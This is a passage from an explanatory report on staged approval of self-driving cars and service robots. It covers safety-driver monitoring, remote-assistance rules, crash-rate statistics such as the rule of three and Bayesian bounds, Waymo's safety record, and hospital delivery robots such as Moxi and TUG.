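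California was right that the raw total of takeovers is a poor measure of safety, but it should have kept collecting records of the individual events. If a company records 500 takeovers and five of them prevented a crash, the important number is five, and the department needs a way to check that the company found them all. It could require a log of every takeover and have outside reviewers examine a random sample, using simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had waited. This would cost more than a spreadsheet of failures, but drivers could take over early as a precaution without it counting against the company.

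### Supervisors get worse as machines get better

The masking example assumed that the driver always catches 99 per cent of mistakes, but the catch rate may fall as the car improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice at the task and has to perform it suddenly when something unusual has gone wrong. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

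Bainbridge drew on 1940s research by Norman Mackworth, who had volunteers watch a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

Rare problems are also harder to notice than common ones. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening airport bags for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people monitoring consistently reliable automation in a simulated cockpit caught fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability.

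Supervised testing can become more dangerous even as the software improves. If the software goes from one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles to one every 50,000, it makes 20 mistakes per million miles instead of 100. But if the share of mistakes the driver catches falls from 99 to 90 per cent over the same period, supervised crashes double, from one per million miles to two.

These percentages are invented, and laboratory results don't give a catch rate for real safety drivers, who have traffic to watch and know that a mistake could kill someone. The direction of the effect is still worrying because a safety driver's job is hardest near the end of a stage, when the company wants to show that it no longer needs the driver.

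### What investigators found in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The federal National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and each time ignored her earlier movement, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited a second before braking, because Uber wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

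The safety driver could probably have avoided the crash, or made it less severe, if she had been watching the road. She had looked away from the road for about a third of the drive, and looked up about a second before impact. Investigators found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the car because she was distracted by her phone. They also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak oversight of drivers and its failure to address the complacency that automation can produce. A camera inside the car recorded the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings.

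Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in its test cars from two people to one. This reduced supervision, but a rule that only requires a safety driver would allow both arrangements. A regulator that wants to control each step would have to specify how many people must be in the car and what else they have to do while watching the road.

California requires safety drivers to monitor the road, the vehicle and the software. Their training must cover the system's limits and recovery from hazardous situations, and the California DMV expects the training to match the driver's experience to the maturity of the software. But the training rule doesn't mention boredom or fatigue, and only drivers of heavy trucks have to follow the usual limits on working hours. Companies can also shorten shifts, add a second person or install a camera that sounds an alarm when the driver looks away. When Uber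 returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car.

Companies could also measure how well their supervisors pay attention. Airport scanners can insert images of weapons into scans of real bags, which shows how many each screener catches. A car company can plant steering errors on a closed track at the end of a long shift, since doing so on a public road would be unsafe. If drivers caught only 80 per cent of them, the company's record of interventions would probably be missing some of the software's real mistakes.

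### Remote drivers need a permit in California, but remote assistants don't

Once the safety driver leaves, remote staff become the main human check. The California DMV's April 2025 draft rules would have required companies to name every remote driver and remote assistant, and the state would have issued each a permit. The draft described their role as critical to safe operation. The final rules kept the permit only for remote drivers.

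| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time | Gives advice or new goals, or tells the car to stop |
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for three years, with the same clean record as a safety driver | Valid |
| Training | Certified for each driving task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe the risk and how it will reduce it | No matching requirement |

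The California DMV gave two reasons for the change. The permit is meant to help the state check driving records, and remote assistants don't drive. They also change jobs often, so permits for all of them would create a lot of paperwork.

The first reason is sound but incomplete. A speeding ticket from two years ago is little evidence of whether somebody can read a blurry camera image. But an assistant's mistake can still cause a crash. If an assistant wrongly confirms that a closed lane is safe to enter, the car may drive towards a road crew. The state could have replaced the permit with a simple register of assistants and their serious mistakes, so that a company would know if an applicant had been dismissed elsewhere for giving dangerous advice. The rule on assistants also doesn't specify where their licences must be issued, whereas the federal conditions for Zoox require its remote operators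 to be in the United States.

Remote help can hide a car's weaknesses just as a safety driver can. Under the California DMV's rules, a company doesn't have to report an immobilization if a remote assistant gets the stopped car moving with advice alone. Two fleets could report the same number of immobilizations even if one requests help every five miles and the other every five hundred. A regulator that wants to know how well the cars cope alone should ask for the number of requests, how long staff took to answer, and what the cars did while they waited.

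### How many machines can one person supervise?

Published staffing figures vary widely.

| | Remote staff to vehicles | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| China's transport ministry, December 2023 | At least 1 to 3 | Guideline for fully autonomous taxis without staff on board |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 1 to every 15–20 | Assistants for its driverless fleet |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 to 3,000, or 1 to 43 | Assistants on duty at any one time |

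These ratios don't show that one company's software is three times as good as another's, because a person who watches three cars continuously does a different job from one who answers questions from any of 43. The figures may also exclude staff who help passengers, talk to the police or collect stranded cars.

An average can also hide surges in demand. Cruise estimated that its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, a fleet of 200 cars would occupy six assistants on average, so ten would usually be enough. But if a power cut switched off the traffic lights and 40 cars needed help at once, 30 would have to wait, perhaps in the middle of junctions.

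Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm this. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, there were so many requests that answers came late, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo's normal staffing level had depended on the cars not all needing help at the same time.

California requires companies to explain how they set the number of available assistants, but it sets no minimum ratio. Nor are staffing changes on the list of changes that require new test miles and a fresh review of a driverless testing permit. A company could apparently reduce supervision considerably, from one assistant for every five cars to one for every forty, without passing another gate. It would be better to treat a large change in the ratio as a new stage and test it first with a simulated surge of requests.

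### Robots that people steer from elsewhere

Delivery and household robots can look more autonomous than they are. In 2019, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia were guiding Kiwibots, small robots that delivered food in Berkeley, California. Each worker handled up to three robots and sent new directions every few seconds. A customer who saw only the robot could easily have assumed it was navigating on its own.

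The robotics company 1X was more open about this when it began taking orders for its household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. If the robot doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee controls it remotely and can see inside the home, including the bedroom, through its cameras. A neatly folded shirt may therefore be the employee's work rather than the robot's. The company can use these sessions to teach the robot new skills.

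Remote operation is a reasonable way to start, because a person can handle situations that the software can't. But it requires separate records of the hours under human control and the hours under software control, so that a care home doesn't mistake an employee's skill for evidence that the robot is safe on its own. If an employee steers a robot through 300 of its first 400 hours there, all 400 provide some evidence about its motors, balance and grip. Only the other 100 show how it behaves when its own software chooses the movements, and those may be the easier hours, since people tend to take over for difficult jobs.

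## How much safe operation proves

A delivery robot that makes 100 trips without human help and never hits anyone may still be dangerous. If it hits somebody on one trip in 200, it has about a 61 per cent chance of completing 100 trips without a collision. A clean record rules out only collision rates so high that the robot would almost certainly have hit someone already.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance of a collision on each trip, and assume that it never changes and that the trips are independent. The chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest collision rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

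(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 100 trips without a collision, the 95 per cent upper bound on a robot's collision rate is about 3 per cent, or one collision in 33 trips. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this kind of confidence means that a system with a higher rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. The probability that the robot's rate is below the bound also depends on how safe it seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 per cent.

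If a car drives 50,000 miles without a crash, the upper bound on its crash rate is 3/50,000 per mile, or 60 crashes per million miles. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, according to figures from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have a 13 per cent chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

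Eide and Holt's proposed gate for care robots has the same weakness. Even if a robot completes the minimum 400 supervised hours without an intervention, the 95 per cent upper bound on its intervention rate is 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the gate's limit of 0.25. A site would need 1,200 hours without an intervention to show with the same confidence that the robot meets the limit.

Road deaths are so rare that testing whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers takes enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that, given the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no worse. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour (Strigini, 2021).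 Zhao and colleagues report that, in RAND's analysis, showing that the cars are 20 per cent better than people takes about 5 billion miles.

In California, a company must drive at least 50,000 miles before it can apply for a permit. That is about 1/5,500 of Kalra and Paddock's distance, and the miles needn't be free of crashes.

The formula also assumes that future conditions will match those already tested and that failures are independent. A thousand cars that each drive 50 miles on the same sunny day cover 50,000 miles but meet only one day's weather. Failures can also cluster, so Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider independence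 a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but they warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving.

### Only some of the miles are relevant

If 2 per cent of a car's 50,000 test miles were at night in the rain, only 1,000 miles provide direct evidence about that condition. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3,000 crashes per million miles, or one every 333 miles, compared with 60 per million for the whole test.

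The total mileage can be badly misleading if the company then moves to a rainier city. Suppose a car crashes once per million miles in ordinary conditions but 500 times per million on rainy nights, which make up 2 per cent of its 50,000 test miles. It should have about 0.55 crashes during the test, so it has a 58 per cent chance of finishing without one. In a city where rainy nights make up 20 per cent of its driving, the same car and software would crash 101 times per million miles instead of 11. That is well above 60, the highest rate that seemed consistent with a crash-free test.

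To get the bound for rainy nights down to 60 per million, the company needs 50,000 clean miles in those conditions. If it keeps driving its usual mixture of conditions, that will take 2.5 million miles. It would need far less driving if it sent its test cars out whenever it rains after dark.

### Smaller crashes and simulated ones

A company can get useful numbers sooner by counting events that happen more often than deaths. The table lists four kinds of event and applies the rule of three to each. The first rate is the national one that Kalra and Paddock used. The others are human benchmarks for ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operates, taken from *Safety Impact*, the company's page of crash statistics.

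| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to show a car is no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 800,000 |

Judging safety by minor crashes requires an extra assumption, that a car with few minor crashes will also have few fatal ones. Researchers could estimate the number of minor crashes per death for human drivers, but driverless cars crash in different ways. Jang's preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared federal reports of crashes by driverless cars with a national sample of human crashes from 2021 to 2024. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was only 23 to 46 per cent as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving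 a single vehicle was 19 to 56 per cent as large. The human ratio of minor crashes to deaths may therefore be too high or too low for driverless cars.

Takeovers by safety drivers are even more frequent, but Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on extrapolating the trend in takeovers. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests.

Simulation can produce rare situations on demand. *TeraSim* (2025) ran about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. It would have been irresponsible to measure this on public roads. However, the simulator gave the software the correct position of every surrounding object and the state of every traffic light, so the test could reveal bad decisions but not failures of perception, such as missing a cyclist in the dark. A low crash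 rate in simulation is convincing only if somebody has shown that the simulator reproduces what cars meet on the road.

### Combining a clean record with earlier evidence

Before a robot enters service, engineers have inspected its design, tested its brakes and run it in simulation. Conservative Bayesian inference combines their confidence at that point with the robot's later record, using the most pessimistic assumption about whatever they don't know.

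Take a hospital that will accept at most one collision per 1,000 trips. Before the first trip, its engineers are 80 per cent confident that the robot is so much better than this that they can ignore its collisions. They have no idea how bad it is otherwise. The method assumes that in this case the robot only just misses the target, since a much worse robot would reveal itself sooner. A robot that collides once per 1,000 trips has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 clean ones, so after 1,000 clean trips the engineers' confidence should be:

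0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37) ≈ 0.92

They reach 95 per cent confidence after about 1,560 clean trips, compared with 3,000 under the rule of three. If they had started with only 20 per cent confidence, they would need about 4,330 trips.

Zhao and colleagues do the same calculation for deaths on the road. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that they are at least as safe. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident, it takes 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's figure. However many miles the cars drive without a death, the assessor can never use this method to claim that they are more than a hundred times safer.

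The saving therefore depends on whether the initial confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can check these more thoroughly than machine learning. A safety case can set out the argument for that confidence so that outsiders can challenge it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high initial confidence could bring the required testing down to a feasible level. This also gives a company a reason to overstate its confidence. Bishop and colleagues give two examples of systems that had serious flaws despite expensive development and checking. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

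Doubts about a new place can also greatly increase the mileage required. Suppose the cars have driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the company wants to operate in another. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for them, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent confident, they require 170 million, more than the first city needed. The second city can need more because the assessor had a strong separate reason to believe the cars were safe in the first, but has only a comparison for the second.

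### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest record now available. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance.

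| Crashes with | Difference from human drivers | Estimated number avoided |
|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | −95% | 55 |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | −82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | −82% | 841 |
| An injured pedestrian | −93% | 87 |
| An injured cyclist | −86% | 56 |
| An injured motorcyclist | −82% | 36 |

These differences are too large to be luck. The figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 at the benchmark rate. Even the 95 per cent upper bound on a count of three, roughly eight, is 86 per cent below the benchmark.

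Waymo takes its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upwards because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo did the analysis itself, but its methods come from peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

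Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Other drivers may have caused many of the remaining rear-end crashes. In the more severe ones in Jang's data, which cover all companies, the automated vehicle was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the car in front. Its braking could still have contributed to some of the crashes in which it was hit from behind.

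Waymo's 271 million miles don't show whether its cars cause fewer deaths, even though the total is close to Kalra and Paddock's distance. Their calculation requires every mile to be free of deaths and the cars to stay the same, whereas Waymo's total combines many software versions. The company doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small to detect a statistically significant difference. It has also simulated fatal crashes involving human drivers that happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

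An independent check supports the main result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, and found 68 per cent fewer than for human drivers, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results don't contradict each other, because Waymo used a different outcome, period and benchmark, but the gap shows how much those choices affect the result for a single city.

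Critics have also pointed to several limits on what the comparison covers:

- Motorways were outside the IIHS study, and they account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's own comparison leaves them out too.
- Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, as analysts told Quartz (2026).
- Driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes that Jang compared and 66 per cent of the human ones. Empty cars explained about 42 per cent of that gap.
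- The average human driver includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars.

Waymo has a good answer to the point about empty cars. Its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. On the point about older cars, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. Waymo doesn't have a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

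There is strong evidence that Waymo's service, including the remote assistants who help its cars, injures fewer people on city streets than average human drivers do. The evidence is much weaker for motorways or snow, and it doesn't apply to other companies.

### Companies that don't report their mileage

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars drive or whether a person was supervising them. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, and IIHS complains that other companies don't. Its researchers attributed 10 police-reportable crashes to Zoox over the study period. Zoox's crash rate was two and a half times that of human drivers if it drove 1 million miles in that time, but a quarter of theirs if it drove 10 million.

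The law still lets such companies expand. When Zoox received its federal exemption for paid rides, a lawyer for the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told AP there was "no data behind the promises". A company with a poor record has more reason than Waymo to keep its mileage private, so treating Waymo's results as typical of the industry would be a mistake.

Because mileage data is missing, Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates. This comparison can include every company that files reports, but it can't show whether any company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do. IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage. Such reporting is a basic requirement for staged approval, since a regulator can't apply even the rule of three without knowing the mileage.

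### Letting exposure grow with the evidence

A company that had to collect 275 million clean miles before carrying the public would probably never start, because driving that far takes a large service. Staging lets it start small and limits the harm it can do before it learns more. After n clean miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about 3/n, so the expected number of crashes over the next m miles is at most about 3m/n, at the same confidence level.

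After 50,000 clean miles, another 50,000 could therefore bring up to three crashes on average. If the regulator caps that figure at 0.3, it can allow only 5,000 more miles before the next gate. After 500,000 clean miles, the same cap allows 50,000 more. Each stage can thus add only 10% to the total, so it takes about 90 clean stages to get from 50,000 miles to 275 million. With a cap of three, each stage can double the total, and it takes 13.

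Even the looser cap helps when a car is more dangerous than its record suggests. Suppose a car's true rate is 20 crashes per million miles, about five times the human rate, but by luck it has driven 50,000 miles without a crash. A company that immediately launches 1,000 such cars, each driving 100 miles a day, should expect 60 crashes in the first 30 days. If the company instead doubles the total distance at each stage, and stops at the next gate after any crash, it should expect about two crashes in total.

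Bishop and colleagues allow a fleet to grow faster by taking prior confidence into account. In their example, a company is 80 per cent confident that its cars are safe enough to make the risk in a short trial negligible, and it wants at most a 10 per cent chance of a mishap in each stage. One car drives for the first month. As long as nothing goes wrong, three cars may drive for the next month and nine for the month after. By then the cars have driven for a combined 13 months without a mishap, which supports another 39 months of driving, or 4.3 months for a fleet of nine.

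The tripling assumes the worst kind of hidden fault, one that is likely to escape the first stage and appear in the second. A car with such a fault has about a 61 per cent chance of a clean first month. A clean month lowers the probability that the car is faulty from 20 to about 13 per cent. A faulty car then has a 77 per cent chance of a mishap during the next three car-months, so the overall chance of a mishap is 13 per cent of 77 per cent, or about 10 per cent. Greater prior confidence that the car has no fault allows faster growth. To be 95 per cent sure of no mishap in the next stage, a company needs 82 per cent prior confidence if the stage is as long as all its past driving, and 92 per cent if it is five times as long.

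The calculation assumes that neither the cars nor the conditions change, and a single mishap erases the confidence gained from safe operation. This method suits a truck in a mine or the first months of a taxi trial. A large taxi fleet will eventually have crashes even if it is very safe, and its operator then needs ordinary crash statistics like Waymo's.

A cap on expected harm doesn't remove the objection that staged approval is an experiment on the public. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on testing autonomous systems, argues that expanding autonomy based on accident-free mileage alone exposes other road users to undue risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) reports the opposing view of Bishop and colleagues, that this kind of gradual expansion is inevitable because any claim of safety made beforehand may be wrong.

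The talk proposes basing each expansion on the safety case instead of mileage. For example, if the safety case claims that the car always detects people on crutches, and the car then misses one who is out of its path, the expansion would stop before anyone was hurt. A regulator could combine this approach with a cap on expected harm.

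## What hospital and service robots have shown in use

Robots have made millions of deliveries in hospitals and restaurants and on streets, but their makers publish far less about this work than Waymo does about its driving. Most figures are companies' own counts of completed jobs, and independent studies usually cover a few wards or a single nursing home. A large count shows that customers keep using a robot, but not how often people had to rescue it or whether they supervise it less than they did at the start.

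### Moxi's first month on a ward

Moxi, built by Diligent Robotics, is a wheeled hospital robot with an arm and a gripper. *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice* (Tietze and McBride, 2020) describes its trials at three Texas hospitals, each of which used it on one ward for about a month. The American Nurses Association published the case study and worked on it with Diligent.

| Hospital | Ward | Some of the tasks | Reported result |
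|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Health Presbyterian, Dallas | 21 beds, neurology | Admission kits, water, used linen, samples to the laboratory | About 5 minutes per nurse per patient |
| University of Texas Medical Branch, Galveston | 16 beds, medical and surgical | Clean linen, restocking the supply room | None given |
| Houston Methodist | 20 beds, medical and surgical | Linen, daily supplies, checks of fall-risk signs | Over 1,150 tasks, perhaps 3.5 staff hours saved a day |

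The case study has no comparison ward, and Diligent supplied the Houston figures. The organisers chose hospitals known for innovation and willing to test a robot, partly because they were near the company's office. Galveston planned to measure usability with a questionnaire, but the case study doesn't give the results.

Moxi could find its way along a corridor and pick up a kit, but it relied on nurses and engineers to decide which kit to take where. In Dallas, the nurses in charge of each shift filled in forms listing what each patient needed, and Diligent's engineers then programmed Moxi to bring the supplies at the right times. None of the hospitals had connected the robot to its electronic health records. A hospital that counted only the hours Moxi worked without an attendant would have missed the planning that nurses and engineers did for it.

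Tietze and McBride sorted 119 staff comments into 33 themes, 16 positive and 17 neutral or negative. Nurses liked having water and supplies nearby and walking less. Some complained that the day shift was too crowded for the robot, Moxi, to move around on demand, so nothing happened until 11 am. Linen costs fell on one ward, where Moxi left clean linen outside the door, and rose on another. Linen left inside a patient's room became an expense even if nobody used it.

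In Houston, the signs outside patients' rooms matched the patients' recorded risk of falling within 30 to 45 minutes of every change. This is useful, but the case study doesn't report whether fewer patients fell. It also treats the management of failures as beyond its scope, so it has no count of failed deliveries, collisions or rescues, which an approval gate would need most.

The Houston hospital widened the robot's job during the month. On five days in the third and fourth weeks, Moxi also fetched one-off orders from the hospital's central supply department. The department's director wanted faster deliveries, and the case study mentions no safety threshold the robot had to meet first. The hospital and the company seem to have expanded the trial because the new job looked useful.

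### From three wards to more than 25 hospitals

Diligent has reported rapid growth since then. It announced its millionth delivery in *Not a Pilot, Not a Prototype* (2025). By October 2025 it claimed over 1.25 million deliveries and a presence in more than 25 American hospitals, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). The announcements came about eight months apart, which implies roughly 1,000 deliveries a day, or 40 per hospital.

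Between those two announcements, Diligent Robotics reported 1.1 million deliveries, 125,000 lift rides and over 30 health systems. A health system usually owns several hospitals, so this is hard to reconcile with "more than 25 hospitals" unless Diligent lost customers or used the terms loosely. The company also reported only about one lift ride for every nine deliveries, so either most trips stayed on one floor, which is easier for a robot, or it began counting lift rides later than deliveries.

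An early report on Moxi, IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals*, described a robot that picked supplies out of cupboards and took them to patients' rooms. Diligent now mostly advertises the delivery of medicines and laboratory samples, which requires less manipulation because staff can load them into the robot's drawers. But a lost or misdirected medicine can do more harm than a lost towel, and in the Texas trials staff could not put medicines in the bins outside patients' rooms because the bins had no locks. Adding medicines widened the robot's scope, and locked storage was a sensible condition for doing so.

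A bigger change began in August 2026 with Moxi 2.0. In The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Diligent's founder, Andrea Thomaz, said that the first robots often had to move conservatively and that the new one could move with more confidence "without compromising safety". Diligent also claims that Moxi 2.0 processes its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster, resolves more problems without help and can work up to 18 hours a day. Fewer calls for help would mean more of the autonomy that staged approval is meant to govern. Diligent decided that the robot was ready and hospitals chose whether to order it, but the article gives no threshold that it had to pass and no number of interventions or injuries for either version.

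The American Nurses Association's *CONCERN Implementation Toolkit* describes a planned pilot at ChristianaCare, a health system in Delaware, that would have tested a different kind of autonomy. Moxi was to use health records and AI to work out what nurses needed before they asked. ChristianaCare planned to use six robots across 11 wards with more than 400 nurses, and to study the effects on nurses, other staff and patients. With that many wards, a hospital could introduce the robot on some before others and compare them, which would provide much better evidence than a month on one ward.

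### Counting the hours saved

Children's Hospital Los Angeles told The Robot Report that Moxi had completed more than 40,000 deliveries and saved staff over 16,000 hours of work. That is about 24 minutes per delivery. An earlier Robot Report article gave Diligent's figure for the robot's average task time, which was 20 to 26 minutes. The hospital may therefore have counted the time the robot took as time its staff saved.

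These are not the same, because a nurse may walk faster than the robot or collect three things on one trip, and somebody still has to load and unload the robot. The Houston figures imply a saving of five to six minutes per task. At that rate, 40,000 deliveries would save about 3,700 hours, less than a quarter of the hospital's figure. The Los Angeles trips were probably longer than the Houston ones, many of which stayed on a single ward, so the true saving could lie anywhere between the two. To find out, the hospital would have to measure the time its staff spend on errands with and without the robot.

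Claims from other hospitals have the same problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital robots bolstering nurses energy, time* reports that two robots at Mary Washington Hospital in Virginia saved about 600 hours between February and mid-April, or roughly four to six hours per robot per day. The American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses* cites a suggestion from the website Nurse.org that hospitals consider whether hiring nurses would be a better investment. Richard Booth, a nursing researcher whom Tietze and McBride interviewed, worried that managers would use any time saved to give each nurse more patients.

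### What 1.25 million deliveries could prove

If none of Moxi's 1.25 million deliveries had seriously injured anyone, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate, by the rule of three, would be 3/1,250,000, or 2.4 serious injuries per million deliveries. At 1,000 deliveries a day across the fleet, a rate that high would mean nearly one serious injury a year.

This would be a respectable record for a robot that works among patients, but the published figures don't establish it. Diligent would have to publish a count of injuries alongside the delivery count, define which injuries it considers serious, and explain how it would learn of them. If a visitor trips over a robot and goes home with a broken wrist, the hospital may never connect the injury to the robot. If only half of such injuries reached the company's records, finding none there would support a bound of 4.8 per million, not 2.4.

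The bound also depends on how much help the robot had. If an employee accompanied or remotely guided Moxi on nine deliveries out of ten, it would have made only 125,000 deliveries alone, and the bound for those would be 24 per million. Diligent would need to publish the number of deliveries at each level of supervision, the number of interventions and the software version in use. The rate at which porters with trolleys injure people would also be a useful comparison, since a hospital without the robot still has to move its medicines.

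Even a complete record from hospitals would not fully cover use in housing for older people, the company's next market, where the same gentle bump could do more harm.

### Why some wards resented TUG

TUG, an older delivery robot from the Pittsburgh company Aethon, pulls or carries carts of medicines, meals, linen and samples. It finds its way with infrared and ultrasonic sensors, which Machine Design's *Robots making rounds* calls "light whiskers". Aethon employs remote staff who can help when a robot gets stuck.

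The best-known independent study of such a robot, *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008), found that its success depended heavily on the ward. Mutlu and Forlizzi observed and interviewed staff at a hospital that used TUG. Staff on the post-partum wards, which care for mothers and newborns, fitted the robot into their routines and treated it almost as a colleague, but many staff on the medical wards resisted it.

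The medical wards used the same robot and software as the post-natal wards, but they had sicker patients, busier corridors and more urgent work. Nurses there had little patience for interruptions, and the robot announced its arrival aloud whether or not anyone was free. Equipment left in the corridor often blocked its path. Many nurses felt they did extra work for the robot while other departments got the benefit. Boinot adds in *A robot as a co-worker?* that the person who loaded linen on the post-natal wards did not also have to transport patients, so somebody was always there when the robot came.

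This makes a single hospital-wide approval risky. A hospital that tried the robot on a maternity ward and then approved it for the whole building would have tested it where the job was easiest. Nurses' feelings about the robot can also distort the evidence. Those who dislike it may stop using it, which reduces the number of failures, while those who like it may clear its path without recording that they helped. A hospital should therefore run a supervised trial on at least one of its most crowded wards before it allows the robot everywhere.

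*Use of pharmacy delivery robots in intensive care units* (Summerfield et al., 2011) found that medicines left the pharmacy and reached the wards sooner after a teaching hospital introduced the TUG delivery robot. But the time between a doctor's order and the printing of its label also fell, and the robot plays no part in that step. Something else in the pharmacy had probably improved at the same time, so the whole gain in speed should not be attributed to the robot.

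### Corridors and lifts

Hospitals used delivery robots long before AI could navigate crowds. According to Sena's *Hospital Robotics* (2024), the University of Michigan's medical centre had a fleet in the 1980s that could run more than 700 errands a day and had its own lift. Figures for Moxi suggest only about 40 deliveries per hospital per day, though each site has few Moxi robots, and they share the lifts and corridors with everyone else.

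Sena, a robotics specialist at the architects Foster + Partners, distinguishes robots that stay "off-stage", in areas where only staff go, from those that work near patients. Unlike staff, visitors usually can't learn how to behave around a robot. He recommends corridors wide enough for a robot and an emergency bed to pass each other, and robot routes that avoid evacuation paths. An old hospital can't easily widen its corridors, so it may have to keep robots off some routes or restrict them to quiet hours.

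Diligent advertises that Moxi needs no changes to the building. That makes it cheaper to install, but the robot may still get in the way at busy times such as 9 am. Before a hospital extends a robot's hours or routes, it should know how often the robot blocked a bed, held up a lift or stopped in a doorway, and for how long. A 30-second delay to a linen trolley hardly matters, but the same delay is serious for a patient in cardiac arrest. Counts of completed deliveries don't show these delays because the robot usually completes its delivery anyway.

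### Japanese nursing homes

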